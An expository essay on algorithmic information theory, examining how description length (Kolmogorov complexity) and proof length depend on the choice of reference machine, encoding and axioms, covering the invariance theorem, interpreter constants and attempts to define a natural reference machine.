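# How measures of simplicity and proof length depend on the choice of formalism

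## What do description length and proof length measure?

Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, measures the simplicity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Proof length measures the difficulty of a theorem by the length of its shortest proof. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin introduced description length in the 1960s, and their work grew into the field of algorithmic information theory. Proof length is a topic in mathematical logic and in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need.

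The length of a program usually depends on the language it is written in and the machine it runs on, and the length of a proof usually depends on its axioms and rules. Anyone who draws a conclusion from these lengths therefore has to ask whether it would still hold if these were chosen differently.

### Programs and machines

Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, starts from a string with the short description "32 repetitions of '01'". Written out it takes 64 bits. To turn the remark into a definition, let a machine U be any computable procedure that takes a string of bits p and either runs forever or halts with an output U(p). One can think of U as the interpreter of a programming language, or as a decompressor that unpacks files. A program for x is any p with U(p) = x, and the description length of x is the length ℓ(p) of the shortest one:

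K_U(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Two toy languages illustrate the subscript. Both use a code that Landsman (2026) describes in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, which doubles every bit and appends 01, so that 1010 becomes 1100110001. A machine that reads two bits at a time reads only 00 and 11 until the final 01. In the first language, Print, a program is one encoded string, and the machine outputs the decoded string. In the second, Repeat, a program is an encoded number followed by an encoded block, and the machine outputs that many copies of the decoded block.

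In Print, the program for the 64-bit string is 130 bits long, twice the string's length plus the end marker. In Repeat, the program is 20 bits long, with 14 bits for the number 32 (100000 in binary) and 6 for the block 01. A 64-bit string that is not a repetition of any shorter block takes 130 bits in Print and 134 in Repeat, because the Repeat program uses four extra bits to encode the count "one".

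Those four bits turn any Print program into a Repeat program. No fixed number of extra bits works in the other direction, because describing n copies of 01 takes 4n + 2 bits in Print and at most 2 log₂ n + 10 in Repeat, a gap that grows without limit. The theory avoids languages as weak as Print by measuring lengths on a universal machine, one that can imitate every other. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, give Solomonoff's definition: U is universal if for every machine V there is a fixed string v such that U, given v followed by any program p, does exactly what V does with p. Solomonoff called v the "translation instructions". Its length is the interpreter constant, the number of extra bits U needs to run V's programs. The universal machine chosen for measuring lengths is called the reference machine.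 Any two universal machines can imitate each other, so their description lengths for the same object differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. This is the invariance theorem.

Some textbooks require a machine only to be optimal, which is a weaker condition than universality. A machine is optimal if its description lengths exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant, however it achieves this. An optimal machine may accept only programs of even length, which no universal machine can do. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal machine there is a universal one that assigns exactly the same description length to every string, so the weaker definition adds no new measures of complexity.

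The doubling trick also makes the set of programs prefix-free (or self-delimiting), meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so the machine can detect where a program ends from the program itself. It takes fewer bits to double only the binary numeral for a string's length and then write the string unchanged. This shortens the encoding of the irregular 64-bit string from 130 bits to 80. Landsman uses this method to show that K_U(x) is at most ℓ(x) + 2 log₂ ℓ(x) plus a constant. From here on, K_U means the prefix-free version unless stated otherwise. Numbers, pairs and functions must first be coded as strings, and the choice of coding is another convention.

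Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. There are 2⁹⁰ − 1 programs with fewer than 90 bits and 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of these strings has a description length below 90. This holds on every machine, although which strings have short descriptions may vary between machines. No algorithm can compute K_U(x). One can run all programs in parallel and record the length of the shortest one found so far that outputs x. The recorded lengths are upper bounds that eventually reach the true value, but some shorter program may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will halt.

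### From program length to a prior

A prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before the data come in. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) illustrates the need for one with a man who walks past houses numbered 1, 2 and 3. He expects 4 next, but the numbers could also be the primes (with 1 included), which would make the next number 5. Both rules fit everything he has seen, and he prefers the first because it is simpler. This preference is Occam's razor, and using it in calculations requires a measure of simplicity.

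Some constraints on the weights also have nothing to do with simplicity. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, so a weight that starts at zero stays at zero. Every hypothesis should therefore start above zero. The weights must also add up to no more than one, so over an infinite list they can't all be equal and must shrink toward zero.

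Giving each program p the weight 2 to the power −ℓ(p) meets all these requirements. If a machine's input bits are chosen by tossing a fair coin, the chance that they begin with a particular 20-bit program is 2⁻²⁰. If the programs are prefix-free, no input can begin with two of them, so these events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to at most one. The scheme fails without this condition. If every binary string were a program, the 2ⁿ programs of each length n would have a total weight of one, so the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

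The Solomonoff prior applies this weighting to data that arrive bit by bit. It uses a monotone machine, which reads its input from left to right, writes its output from left to right and never erases, and need not halt. The probability of seeing data that begin with x is

M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output on U begins with x.

"Minimal" means that the sum leaves out any program that merely extends one already counted. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M_U(x1) / M_U(x). The shortest programs dominate the sum, so M_U(x) is roughly 2 to the power −K_U(x), as Hutter notes. Longer programs that fit the data still add a little, so the prior favours simple explanations without excluding complex ones. M_U is not quite a probability distribution, because some programs print x and then print nothing more. The probabilities of x0 and x1 can therefore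 add up to less than the probability of x, as Young (2026) explains in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*.

Lengths appear in the formula's exponent, so if changing the reference machine adds a fixed number of bits, it divides the probability by a fixed factor. A hypothesis that needs 20 bits on one machine and 30 on another is 1,024 times less probable on the second. *Realism about the external world* (2026) states that, for any two universal machines, the two priors stay within constant factors of each other on all strings. Whether a factor of 1,024 is tolerable depends on how the probabilities will be used.

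### Theories and proofs

Here, a theory is a set of axioms whose theorems a program can list. A proof system supplies the rules of inference and the notation. A proof is formal if checking it takes no insight. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, requires that for every proof system a computer can decide, in time at most polynomial in the length of the input, whether a given string is a proof of a given formula. In the usual systems, a proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The most common rule, modus ponens, allows B to be inferred from A and "if A then B".

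Proof length here means the number of symbols in the proof. The main alternative is to count lines, and the two counts can differ greatly because a single line may contain a very long formula. Length also depends on whether the proof is written as a sequence or a tree. In a sequence, a lemma can be reused once it has been proved, while a tree needs a separate copy of the lemma's proof for each use. A chain of 30 lemmas, each of which uses the previous one twice, takes a few dozen lines as a sequence but more than a billion when unrolled directly into a tree.

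Pudlak writes ‖A‖ for the length of the shortest proof of A in a given system, and sets it to infinity if A has no proof. In a system with modus ponens, ‖B‖ is at most ‖A‖ + ‖if A then B‖ + the length of B + a constant, since one can write the two proofs one after the other and add B as the last line. Unlike the search for a shortest description, the search for a proof of bounded length doesn't run into the halting problem. One can find out whether A has a proof of at most a thousand symbols by checking every string up to that size, which is far too slow to use in practice but always finishes. For theories with enough arithmetic, however, no algorithm can give a general bound on how long to search before concluding that A has no proof.

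The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Some of its axioms state the basic facts about zero, the successor operation (adding one), addition and multiplication. The rest express induction, which says that if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction is a scheme that yields one axiom for each property PA's language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can check whether a given sentence is one of them.

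Formulas and proofs are strings, and numbers can encode strings, so arithmetic can express facts about proofs. For a theory T, Con(T) is the arithmetical sentence stating that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of T. Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about provability in 1931. The first, in the sharper form due to J. Barkley Rosser, states that any consistent theory T with enough arithmetic has a sentence in its language that it neither proves nor refutes. The second states that such a theory does not prove Con(T). Both theorems concern provability in one theory at a time, and a sentence that one theory leaves open is trivially provable in another that has it as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* therefore warns against reading them as the discovery of truths that cannot be proved in any theory.

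Proof length can depend drastically on the choice of axioms. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) has no proof in PA, so its proof length there counts as infinite, but it has a one-line proof in the theory that adds Con(PA) as an axiom. Stronger axioms can also shorten the proofs of theorems already provable in the weaker theory, which is called speed-up. The same theorems can usually be derived from more than one set of axioms, and Pudlak points out that the shortest proof of a formula may differ from one set to the next. He therefore prefers to speak of an axiomatization.

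A universal machine can run any other machine's programs once a fixed prefix is added, but no theory plays the same role for proofs, because every consistent extension of PA whose axioms a machine can recognise is also incomplete. We therefore need to study separately how proof length changes when new rules or notation leave the theorems the same, and how it changes when new axioms add theorems.

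### Where agents use these lengths

Agent theory, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, uses both quantities. The best-known use is weighting hypotheses by description length. An agent that does not know its environment can treat each possible environment as a program, give each program a Solomonoff-type weight, and choose the action with the highest expected reward, as AIXI does.

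Some agents reason about programs, including other agents' programs, by searching for proofs. FairBot, for example, is a program that cooperates in a game exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. To make sure the search ends, practical versions check only proofs up to a set length, counted in symbols in a particular proof system.

Proof length can also rank mathematical claims that nobody has settled. An agent with limited time may want to treat a false statement as plausible if every refutation of it is long, or to ask what would follow if a program returned a value it does not actually return. Proposals for such agents measure how far a claim is from being obvious by the length of its shortest proof or refutation.

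### Growth rates, comparisons and actions

A change of formalism threatens some of these uses more than others, because they depend on different features of the numbers. Growth rates are the safest. On every universal machine, the description length of n copies of 01 grows no faster than a multiple of log n, while that of a typical n-bit string grows roughly like n. Shifting the lengths by a constant affects neither statement. Bauwens and colleagues call such results robust, and most theorems in the field are robust or have a close variant that is. *Realism about the external world* slightly overstates this when it asserts that the theorems proved in the field always hold for every universal machine. Bauwens and colleagues mention universal machines on which plain complexity (the version without the prefix-free condition) takes only even values and others on which it takes only odd ones.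 They also cite a less trivial result by An. Muchnik and S. Positselsky, who showed that prefix-free description length is, in one technical sense, maximally hard to compute on some universal machines but not on others. For proofs, the corresponding growth statements are about whether the shortest proofs of a family of theorems lengthen polynomially or exponentially with the size of the theorem.

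Comparisons between two given objects are much less robust to a change of formalism. In Print, the 32 copies of 01 and the irregular 64-bit string tie at 130 bits. In Repeat, the first is simpler by 114 bits. We can define a third language in which the one-bit program 0 outputs the irregular string, and 1 followed by any Repeat program does what that program does in Repeat. The shortest program for the irregular string is then 1 bit long and the shortest for the regular one is 21 bits, which reverses their order in Repeat. The same construction works on universal machines. Proof lengths can be changed in a similar way, since anyone can shorten the proof of a chosen sentence to one line by adopting it as an axiom. A claim that one hypothesis is simpler than another, or one theorem harder, therefore needs a further argument for the formalism in which it holds.

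When an agent has to act, a change of formalism alters its choice only if it crosses a threshold. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives an example in which a test leaves a patient with a 10% chance of cancer, a missed cancer is a loss of 1, and needless treatment is a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is 0.009 with treatment and 0.1 without, so the doctor should treat, and the same holds for any chance of cancer above about 1%. Suppose the 10% came from a prior over programs. A new reference machine that added two bits to the cancer hypothesis alone would cut the odds of cancer from 1:9 to 1:36, and the doctor would still treat. Four extra bits would make the odds 1:144 and reverse the decision. Similarly, an agent that searches for proofs of up to 1,000 symbols would miss a proof that takes 1,100 symbols in its own system, even if the proof takes only 900 in another. More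 data can outweigh a difference in the prior, provided the agent collects the data that would correct it, and which data it collects depends on how it acts.

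## How far can a change of machine move a description length?

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls description length universal because any universal computer gives "roughly the same measure". The proof of the invariance theorem shows how much the measure can differ from one universal computer to another.

Let U and V be universal machines and let x be any string. Since U is universal, some fixed string v serves as its interpreter for V's programs. Now let p be the shortest program for x on V. Then v followed by p is a program for x on U, and it has ℓ(v) + K_V(x) bits. U may also have a shorter program for x, so

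K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + ℓ(v).

V is universal as well, so some string u lets V run U's programs, and K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + ℓ(u). If c is the larger of ℓ(u) and ℓ(v), then

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The first inequality holds even when V is not universal. A universal machine may therefore need more bits than Print or Repeat to describe a particular string, but the excess is at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

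Universal machines, without which the theorem would be vacuous, are easy to build. One such machine, U, uses a programming language with self-delimiting programs. It reads its input from left to right until it has a complete program, then runs that program on the rest of the input. The same construction works for prefix-free description lengths, with a list of all prefix-free machines in place of the programming language.

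### One constant for all strings

The constant c depends on U and V but not on the string. If we fix a string and let the machines vary, the difference between its description lengths has no bound.

Given a universal machine U, a string x and a number d, we can define a new machine V that accepts two kinds of input. If the input begins with 1, V runs U on the remaining bits but loops forever if the output is x. If the input begins with d zeros, V simply runs U on the remaining bits. V is universal because it can run any program of U after d zeros. Yet the shortest program for x is d bits longer on V than on U, while the shortest program for every other string is only one bit longer, and d can be as large as we like. We can also build a machine on which x takes only one bit by reserving the program 0 for it, as the third toy language did for the irregular string.

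This kind of tampering makes the interpreter longer. Suppose x takes 5,000 bits on U and one bit on V. Any interpreter that lets U run V's programs must be at least 4,999 bits long, because the interpreter plus one more bit makes U output x. In effect, the interpreter has to contain x. Some proposals for choosing a natural reference machine rely on the lengths of such interpreters.

Even a small constant can reverse a ranking. Suppose c is 5, and two strings have these description lengths:

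| | On U | On V |
|---|---|---|
| String x | 10 | 6 |
| String y | 9 | 8 |

The lengths of x on U and V differ by 4 and those of y by 1, so both differences are within the limit. But y is simpler on U, while x is simpler on V.

If x has a longer description than y on U, moving to V can shorten x's description by at most ℓ(v) bits and lengthen y's by at most ℓ(u) bits. The order therefore stays the same whenever the difference on U is greater than ℓ(u) + ℓ(v). For example, if ℓ(u) and ℓ(v) are both 5 bits, a difference of 11 bits is enough.

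The same issue arises when someone picks a model by trading its fit to the data against its description length. *Pushout Attachments and Conditional Complexity of Executable Models* (2026) proves that if description length has weight λ in the score, a change of machine moves the best achievable score by at most λc. The model that achieves this score may still change. The paper concludes that the invariance constant does not make the choice of a model from finite data canonical, and that any selection procedure one can run must first fix a machine or a computable code.

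### How large is the constant?

Kolmogorov raised this question in his 1965 paper. Bauwens and colleagues quote his view that any choice of machine is probably arbitrary, but that complexities measured on reasonable machines should differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then be well defined for practical purposes. In 1977 his student Leonid Levin proposed a specific family of machines. He thought that switching between them and other natural choices would change complexities by at most a few hundred bits, and that for one version the difference might stay within several tens. As far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell, nobody has used these machines since.

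Levin wanted smaller constants because description lengths often appear in exponents. Bauwens and colleagues give an example from statistics. Suppose a coin lands tails 1,000 times in a row. If the coin is fair, this sequence has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, as does every other sequence of 1,000 tosses, but this one is suspicious because it is simple. If an event has complexity k, only about 2ᵏ events are at least as simple, so multiplying its probability by 2ᵏ corrects for their number. A small product is evidence against the fair coin.

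If the run of tails has complexity 100, the product is 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. A machine that adds 300 bits to the complexity raises the product to 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, which would change nobody's mind about the coin. For a run of 100 tails with complexity 20, the product is 2⁻⁸⁰, which is still very strong evidence, but another 300 bits would raise it to 2²²⁰ and leave no evidence at all. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of basing a formal standard of statistical proof for use in court on any specific complexity function.

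To replace such guesses with numbers, someone has to specify two machines completely and write interpreters between them. Tromp (2006) did this for two small languages in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*. Lambda calculus is a notation in which everything is a function. Combinatory logic builds its expressions by applying two basic functions, S and K, to each other, and Tromp encodes S as 00, K as 01 and each application as 1. His lambda-calculus machine needs 130 extra bits to run the programs of his combinatory-logic machine, which he calls the first concrete instance of the invariance theorem. In the other direction, he states without proof that 617 bits are enough. It follows that if the description lengths of two strings differ by more than 747 bits on one machine, the other machine ranks the strings in the same order.

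Tromp's later page, *Binary Lambda Calculus*, adds an interpreter for Brainfuck, a programming language with eight instructions. It takes 829 bits in a version of lambda calculus that reads whole bytes. Tromp leaves the reverse, a lambda calculus interpreter written in Brainfuck, as an exercise for "die-hard Brainfuck programmers", so there is a size for only one direction.

Discussions of the constant also often mention the size of a universal machine written in its own language. Bauwens and colleagues cite 425 bits for one that Tromp wrote in combinatory logic. Tromp has also designed smaller machines, including a 232-bit one in lambda calculus, and he reports 5,495 bits for the universal Turing machine in Roger Penrose's book *The Emperor's New Mind*. These sizes are not interpreter constants between two different machines, because a machine's size alone doesn't determine how many bits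 it needs to run another machine's programs.

The other kind is the constant in a theorem about a single machine. The usual example concerns pairs. Write K(y|z) for the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it also receives z as input, and x* for a shortest program for x. Then

K(x, y) ≤ K(x) + K(y|x*) + a constant,

because one can describe the pair by first giving a shortest program for x and then a program that produces y from it. The constant pays for the program that puts the two parts together. Chaitin's version in LISP, an early programming language, takes 2,872 bits. Tromp's took 2,288 in 2006, and Bauwens and colleagues cite 1,876 for a later version. In April 2024, Tromp gave 784 bits in a discussion that Leuenberger (2024) opened with *Relaxing Levin's Coding Theorem*, and his own page now has 657. These are upper bounds that fall as people find better programs and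 better machine designs. Nobody has shown that 657 is the minimum.

Bauwens and colleagues estimate much larger constants, of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, for practical programming languages. They base this on the days of 8-bit computers with 32 kilobytes of memory, when an interpreter or compiler for a language like Pascal could sometimes fit into several kilobytes, or tens of thousands of bits. They stress that the analogy is rough. Their estimate is compatible with Tromp's results, because Tromp chose languages with so few rules that their interpreters are tiny, while Pascal has many more features. Kolmogorov's "hundreds of bits" therefore holds for some carefully chosen machines, but probably not for the languages people usually program in.

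These shifts matter more for short objects than for long ones. A novel as long as *War and Peace* takes millions of bits even when compressed, so a shift of 100,000 bits changes its complexity by a few per cent at most. But even Tromp's 130-bit constant is about twice the length of a 64-bit string. In *LT2C2*, a study of how people try to produce random sequences, Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013) call the dependence on the machine a fundamental problem for short strings.

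On Tromp's machine, a regularity in a short string may not shorten the string's description. A 167-bit program generates the infinite sequence that marks each number as prime or not prime. The machine can also copy any string with a program four bits longer than the string. Copying the first 40 bits of the prime sequence therefore takes 44 bits, far fewer than the prime program needs. The prime program becomes competitive only after more than 160 bits of the sequence, and in practice later, because it must also specify where to stop.

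### Choosing a machine to make constants small

Designing the machine for the purpose can make the constants in theorems very small. Bauwens and colleagues first show this for a single algorithm A, such as the one that reverses a string. On every universal machine, the description length of A(x) exceeds that of x by at most a constant. They reduce this constant to 1 by replacing a universal machine U with a machine U′ that outputs U(p) on input 1p and A(U′(p)) on input 0p. If p is a shortest program for x on U′, then 0p is a program for A(x) that is one bit longer. Because U′ runs p on U when given 1p, no string's description length is more than one bit greater on U′ than on U.

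Their full construction uses the 1,024 ten-bit strings as instructions. It works with plain complexity and with machines that take a program and a second input, y. One instruction runs the original machine, so every description grows by at most ten bits. Another outputs y, so describing a string that the machine has already received takes at most ten bits. Others apply chosen functions, perhaps a hundred of them, to the machine's output or to y. The corresponding theorems then all hold with a constant of 10.

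The formula for pairs takes more work. It says that the complexity of a pair (x, y) is the complexity of x plus that of y given x, up to logarithmic terms. One direction is easy, since the machine can have an instruction that runs a program for x and then a program for y. For the reverse direction, the machine has to list all pairs that have short descriptions on that same machine, so its definition refers to its own program. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem allows such definitions because it lets a program use its own text. The additive constants in the two directions are 20 and 30.

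All this moves information from the programs into the machine. To run the new machine's programs, another machine needs an interpreter that contains all hundred functions, so the interpreter constant can be large even though the constants in the chosen theorems are 10. Leuenberger makes a similar complaint about a textbook proof of Levin's coding theorem, according to which the total weight of all programs for x is close to the weight of the shortest one. The proof gives a constant of four bits, but Leuenberger points out that this is for a contrived reference machine, and expects a much larger constant on the simplest machines.

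Bauwens and colleagues have a use for the construction in mathematical proofs. Proofs that use description length sometimes leave a constant unspecified, even when the result has nothing to do with programs. Their example is a problem about aggregating opinions over t rounds. The standard tools of learning theory give a bound of order t^(2/3), and an argument from Kolmogorov complexity improves this to t^(1/2) but doesn't specify the constant. A machine that makes the constants in the proof small might provide a usable one. It can be as artificial as needed, because the machine doesn't appear in the final result.

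### Which theorems depend on the machine?

Many theorems still hold after a bounded change because they already allow a larger error. For strings of length at most n, for example, the complexity of a pair is at most the sum of the two complexities plus a term of order log n, which can absorb any added constant. Other theorems need a stronger formulation. The statement that complexity is not computable could fail after a bounded change, since a computable function can differ from an uncomputable one by at most 1 everywhere. But the usual proof shows that no computable function stays within a constant of the complexity, and this remains true after any bounded change.

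Other theorems hold on every machine for a different reason. For each n, some n-bit string has a description length of at least n, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ shorter programs. Subtracting 10 from every description length could make this statement false, but then no machine could have the resulting lengths, because more strings would have short descriptions than there are short programs.

Changing the machine can change which finite strings count as random, but not which infinite sequences do. An infinite sequence of bits is random if there is a constant c such that, for every N, its first N bits have a description length of at least N − c. Landsman notes that the smallest such c depends on the machine, but whether one exists does not, so the same infinite sequences are random on every universal machine. A finite string x is usually called random if K_U(x) ≥ ℓ(x), with no constant subtracted.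 Cai, Downey and colleagues (2014), in *Random strings and truth-table degrees of Turing complete C.E. sets*, point out that the sets of random strings on two machines can be quite different, and that it makes no sense to call a given string random without naming a machine.

Some results depend on the choice of universal machine. The simplest example is a machine on which all plain complexities are even. It can be built from any universal machine by putting 1 in front of each program of odd length and 01 in front of each program of even length. Every program then has even length, so every complexity is even and at most two more than before. The new machine is optimal, but it is not universal because it accepts only programs of even length. Exchanging the two prefixes makes all complexities odd.

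We can then make the machine universal without changing any complexity. Bauwens and colleagues observe that a string that begins with a long run of d zeros is compressible, because one can describe the run by giving the number d. If d is large enough, a program that begins with d zeros is never the shortest for its output, since compressing the program would give a shorter description. We can therefore change what the machine does on these inputs without raising any complexity, and have it run a universal machine on whatever follows the d zeros. For large enough d, the new programs are also too long to lower any complexity. This is how they prove that optimal and universal machines have the same complexity functions.

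*Some Questions of Uniformity in Algorithmic Randomness* (2021) remarks that authors often don't distinguish between optimal and universal prefix-free machines. The distinction matters for the probability that a machine outputs x when its input bits come from coin tosses. On a universal machine, this probability is always a random real number, meaning that its binary digits form a random sequence. Bauwens and colleagues credit Joseph Miller with an optimal machine on which it is always a power of two, so its digits follow a trivial pattern. Strings can have the same complexities on both machines, because complexity depends only on the shortest programs.

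An. Muchnik and Positselsky found that prefix-free complexity depends on the machine in a deeper way. Each universal machine determines a set of pairs (x, n) such that x has a description shorter than n bits. For every universal machine, an algorithm that can ask whether given pairs belong to this set can solve the halting problem. Ordinarily, the algorithm may choose each question based on earlier answers, but in a truth-table reduction it must list all its questions in advance, along with its conclusion for every possible combination of answers. They proved that a truth-table reduction is enough to solve the halting problem for some universal machines but not for others.

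Cai and colleagues describe a similar split for random strings. Martin Kummer showed that, for plain complexity, the halting problem has a truth-table reduction to the set of random strings on every universal machine. Muchnik found a universal prefix-free machine for which this fails. Cai and colleagues then showed that only computable problems have a truth-table reduction to the random strings of every universal prefix-free machine. For any finite number of these machines, however, some uncomputable problem has a truth-table reduction to the random strings of each.

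The invariance theorem also fails if programs have a time limit. The time-bounded complexity of x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within a given number of steps. *Relativized depth* (2021) notes that switching to another universal machine can change this length by more than an additive constant. Running a program through an interpreter takes extra steps, so a program that finishes within the limit on one machine may exceed it on another. The proof above still gives a bound, but only if the second machine is allowed more time.

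### Languages that are not universal

A machine can compute everything computable and still not be universal in the sense of the invariance theorem. For example, a machine might require every bit of its input to appear twice, and then run U on the undoubled string. It can output everything that U can, but every description is twice as long, so the gap grows with the length of the description. The definition of a universal machine excludes this one because it requires that imitating another machine add only a fixed number of bits.

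Lambda calculus has the same problem if one measures only the length of the expressions, because an expression that contains a string needs several bits for each bit of the string. Tromp's universal machine avoids this by reading an expression and then passing it the rest of the input as raw data. He attributes the machine's universality to this ability to include arbitrary data in a program. *Lambda Calculus Prior* argues that the guarantee on predictive loss becomes multiplicative for a prior that weights only the expressions, whereas Solomonoff's guarantee is a constant.

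Much larger gaps arise in languages in which every program halts. Let D be a machine that halts on every input and can output every string, and let f be any increasing computable function, such as f(k) = 2ᵏ. For each k, run D on all inputs of up to f(k) bits, which takes finite time because there are finitely many inputs and D always halts. Let x_k be the first string that D has not output. Every description of x_k on D is then longer than f(k) bits. On a universal machine, a program for x_k can consist of this procedure, which has a fixed length, and the number k, which takes about 2 log₂ k bits. If f(k) = 2ᵏ and the procedure takes 500 bits, then for k = 1,000 the description takes around 520 bits on the universal machine and more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits on D. Because f can grow much faster than 2ᵏ, no computable function of the length on the universal machine bounds the length on D.

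Manuel Blum proved a theorem of this kind in 1967 for programs that compute functions. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) states it for total languages, meaning those in which every program halts. Given any total language for functions on the natural numbers and any computable rate of growth f, such as f(n) = 2^(2^n), the language can express some function whose shortest program there has length at least f(n), while an unrestricted language has a program of length n for the same function.

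The proof again uses the fact that all the programs halt. We list the programs of the total language up to some enormous length and define a function whose value at i is one more than the i-th program's output on input i, and zero once the list runs out. This function differs from every function the listed programs compute, so its shortest program in the total language is longer than all of them. Only finitely many of its values are nonzero, so the total language can still express it, as long as the language allows finite tables. An unrestricted language can compute the function with a short program that carries out this construction, but a total language can't, because it cannot contain an interpreter even for itself.

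A restricted language can still be useful for measuring complexity, because a computer can calculate the values. Romano and colleagues designed one for binary strings, with operations such as printing and repeating, and its complexity function is computable in polynomial time. They asked participants to produce random sequences, which were less complex than those of a pseudorandom number generator and became less complex as the participants grew tired. When the researchers fitted the language to part of an individual's output, it predicted the rest better than a fit to the average participant did. They restricted the language deliberately, since a universal machine could also detect patterns that people don't notice, such as the binary digits of π. But the invariance theorem doesn't apply to such a language, so it doesn't limit how much these complexities would change under a different set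 of operations.

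## Can one reference machine be singled out as natural?

Changing the reference machine can change which of two strings is simpler, so the choice of machine matters more than the choice between metres and feet, which never affects which of two things is longer. This dependence would matter less if one machine, or a family of similar machines, had a better claim than the rest to be the standard.

Müller's *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible* gives an extreme example of reserving a one-bit program for a chosen string. Let s be the result of a million coin tosses. On U_nice, a machine we would judge simple, the probability of s is almost certainly about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine, U_bad, prints s on input 0 and, if the input starts with 1, runs U_nice on the rest, so it gives s a probability of more than 1/2. Both machines are universal,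 so universality alone is no reason to prefer U_nice.

### Short interpreters

U_bad needs only one extra bit to run U_nice's programs, but U_nice needs about a million to run U_bad's, because the interpreter must contain s. Under Hutter's "short compiler assumption", if two machines are natural, each has a short interpreter for the other. If "short" means at most 500 bits, then in a set of machines where every pair meets this condition, description lengths on any two machines differ by at most 500 bits, and U_nice and U_bad can't both be in the set.

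The test doesn't determine which of the two to exclude. We could take every machine that seems natural and give it a built-in copy of s that its programs can read. The altered machines have short interpreters for each other, as the originals do, so they form a second family that passes the test about as well as the first.

The boundary of a family is also unclear. Adding s to the memory of U_nice 100 bits at a time, in 10,000 steps, produces a series of machines. Each machine can run the next one's programs with an interpreter that contains the new 100 bits and some fixed overhead. If the overhead is under 400 bits, every neighbouring pair passes the test, although the first and last machines are about a million bits apart.

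Agreeing on one machine for comparison would settle both problems. We could call a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on the agreed machine, and if that machine is U_nice, this rules out U_bad. But choosing the agreed machine is the original problem again, because testing whether it is natural would require another machine to compare it with. Hutter answers that the exact choice hardly matters among intuitively natural machines, since their description lengths will be close. This is reasonable if people agree on which machines those are, but the agreement then comes from their intuitions and not from the theory.

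### Small languages and small machines

Chaitin and Tromp took a more practical approach and published complete languages, Chaitin a version of LISP and Tromp binary lambda calculus. Anyone can count the bits in a program written in either one, and Tromp's interpreters take only a few hundred bits. A language with a definition this short can't have a million-bit string built into it, unless the notation used to define it already contains one.

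Small languages still leave many choices open. For combinatory logic, the code S = 1, K = 00, application = 01 is just as simple as Tromp's S = 00, K = 01, application = 1. An expression made of ten S's contains nine applications, so it takes 29 bits in Tromp's code and 28 in the other. An expression made of ten K's takes 29 and 38. Nothing in combinatory logic favours either code, or favours S and K over other sets of basic functions.

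The length of a universal machine written in its own language is a poor test of naturalness because it is easy to manipulate. A designer can add a one-symbol instruction that means "treat the rest of the input as a program". This makes the length tiny in any language, even one whose machine has a string s stored in its memory.

Jean-Paul Delahaye and Hector Zenil avoid choosing a single universal machine by running all small Turing machines. A machine with four states and two symbols has a table of eight instructions. Each instruction writes a symbol and then either halts or moves left or right and enters one of the four states. That makes 18 options per instruction, so there are 18⁸ such machines, about 11 billion. No four-state machine that halts on a blank tape runs for more than 107 steps, so they can stop any machine that runs longer. The estimated complexity of a string is the negative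 base-2 logarithm of its share of the outputs, a formula motivated by Levin's coding theorem. For example, a string printed by one in 1,024 of the halting machines has an estimated complexity of 10 bits.

This method gives usable numbers for strings of a dozen bits, for which an interpreter constant of even 100 bits would be larger than any difference we wanted to measure. It depends on conventions: two symbols, one tape, this way of halting, and equal weight for every transition table. Any fixed number of states allows only finitely many machines, and so finitely many outputs, which means that almost all strings get no estimate and the invariance theorem doesn't apply. More states would cover more strings, but no algorithm can compute the limit on running time for every number of states. Similar rankings of short strings by estimates from other simple formalisms would be evidence that the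 formalisms people find simple resemble each other, but wouldn't explain why we should prefer them.

### A random walk over machines

Müller tried to determine which machines are natural from interpreter lengths alone, without an agreed starting machine. He proposed letting universal machines simulate one another at random and observing which machines the process reaches most often.

The states of the process are the universal machines. Fixing the first input bit of a universal machine C as 0 or 1 gives two machines that act on the rest of the input. At least one of them is universal. If both are, a coin toss decides which becomes the next state, and if only one is, the process moves to that one. If C has an n-bit interpreter for D, the process gets from C to D in n steps with a probability of at least 2^(−n). From U_bad it moves to U_nice at the first step, because fixing the first bit as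 0 leaves a machine that isn't universal. Getting back would take about a million particular bits.

Müller hoped that this process had a stationary distribution, meaning a set of probabilities for the machines that sum to one and do not change after a further step. The process would then settle into these probabilities from any starting machine. Averaging the probability of a string over all machines, weighted by these probabilities, would give a value that does not depend on any particular machine, and U_bad would have very little weight in the average.

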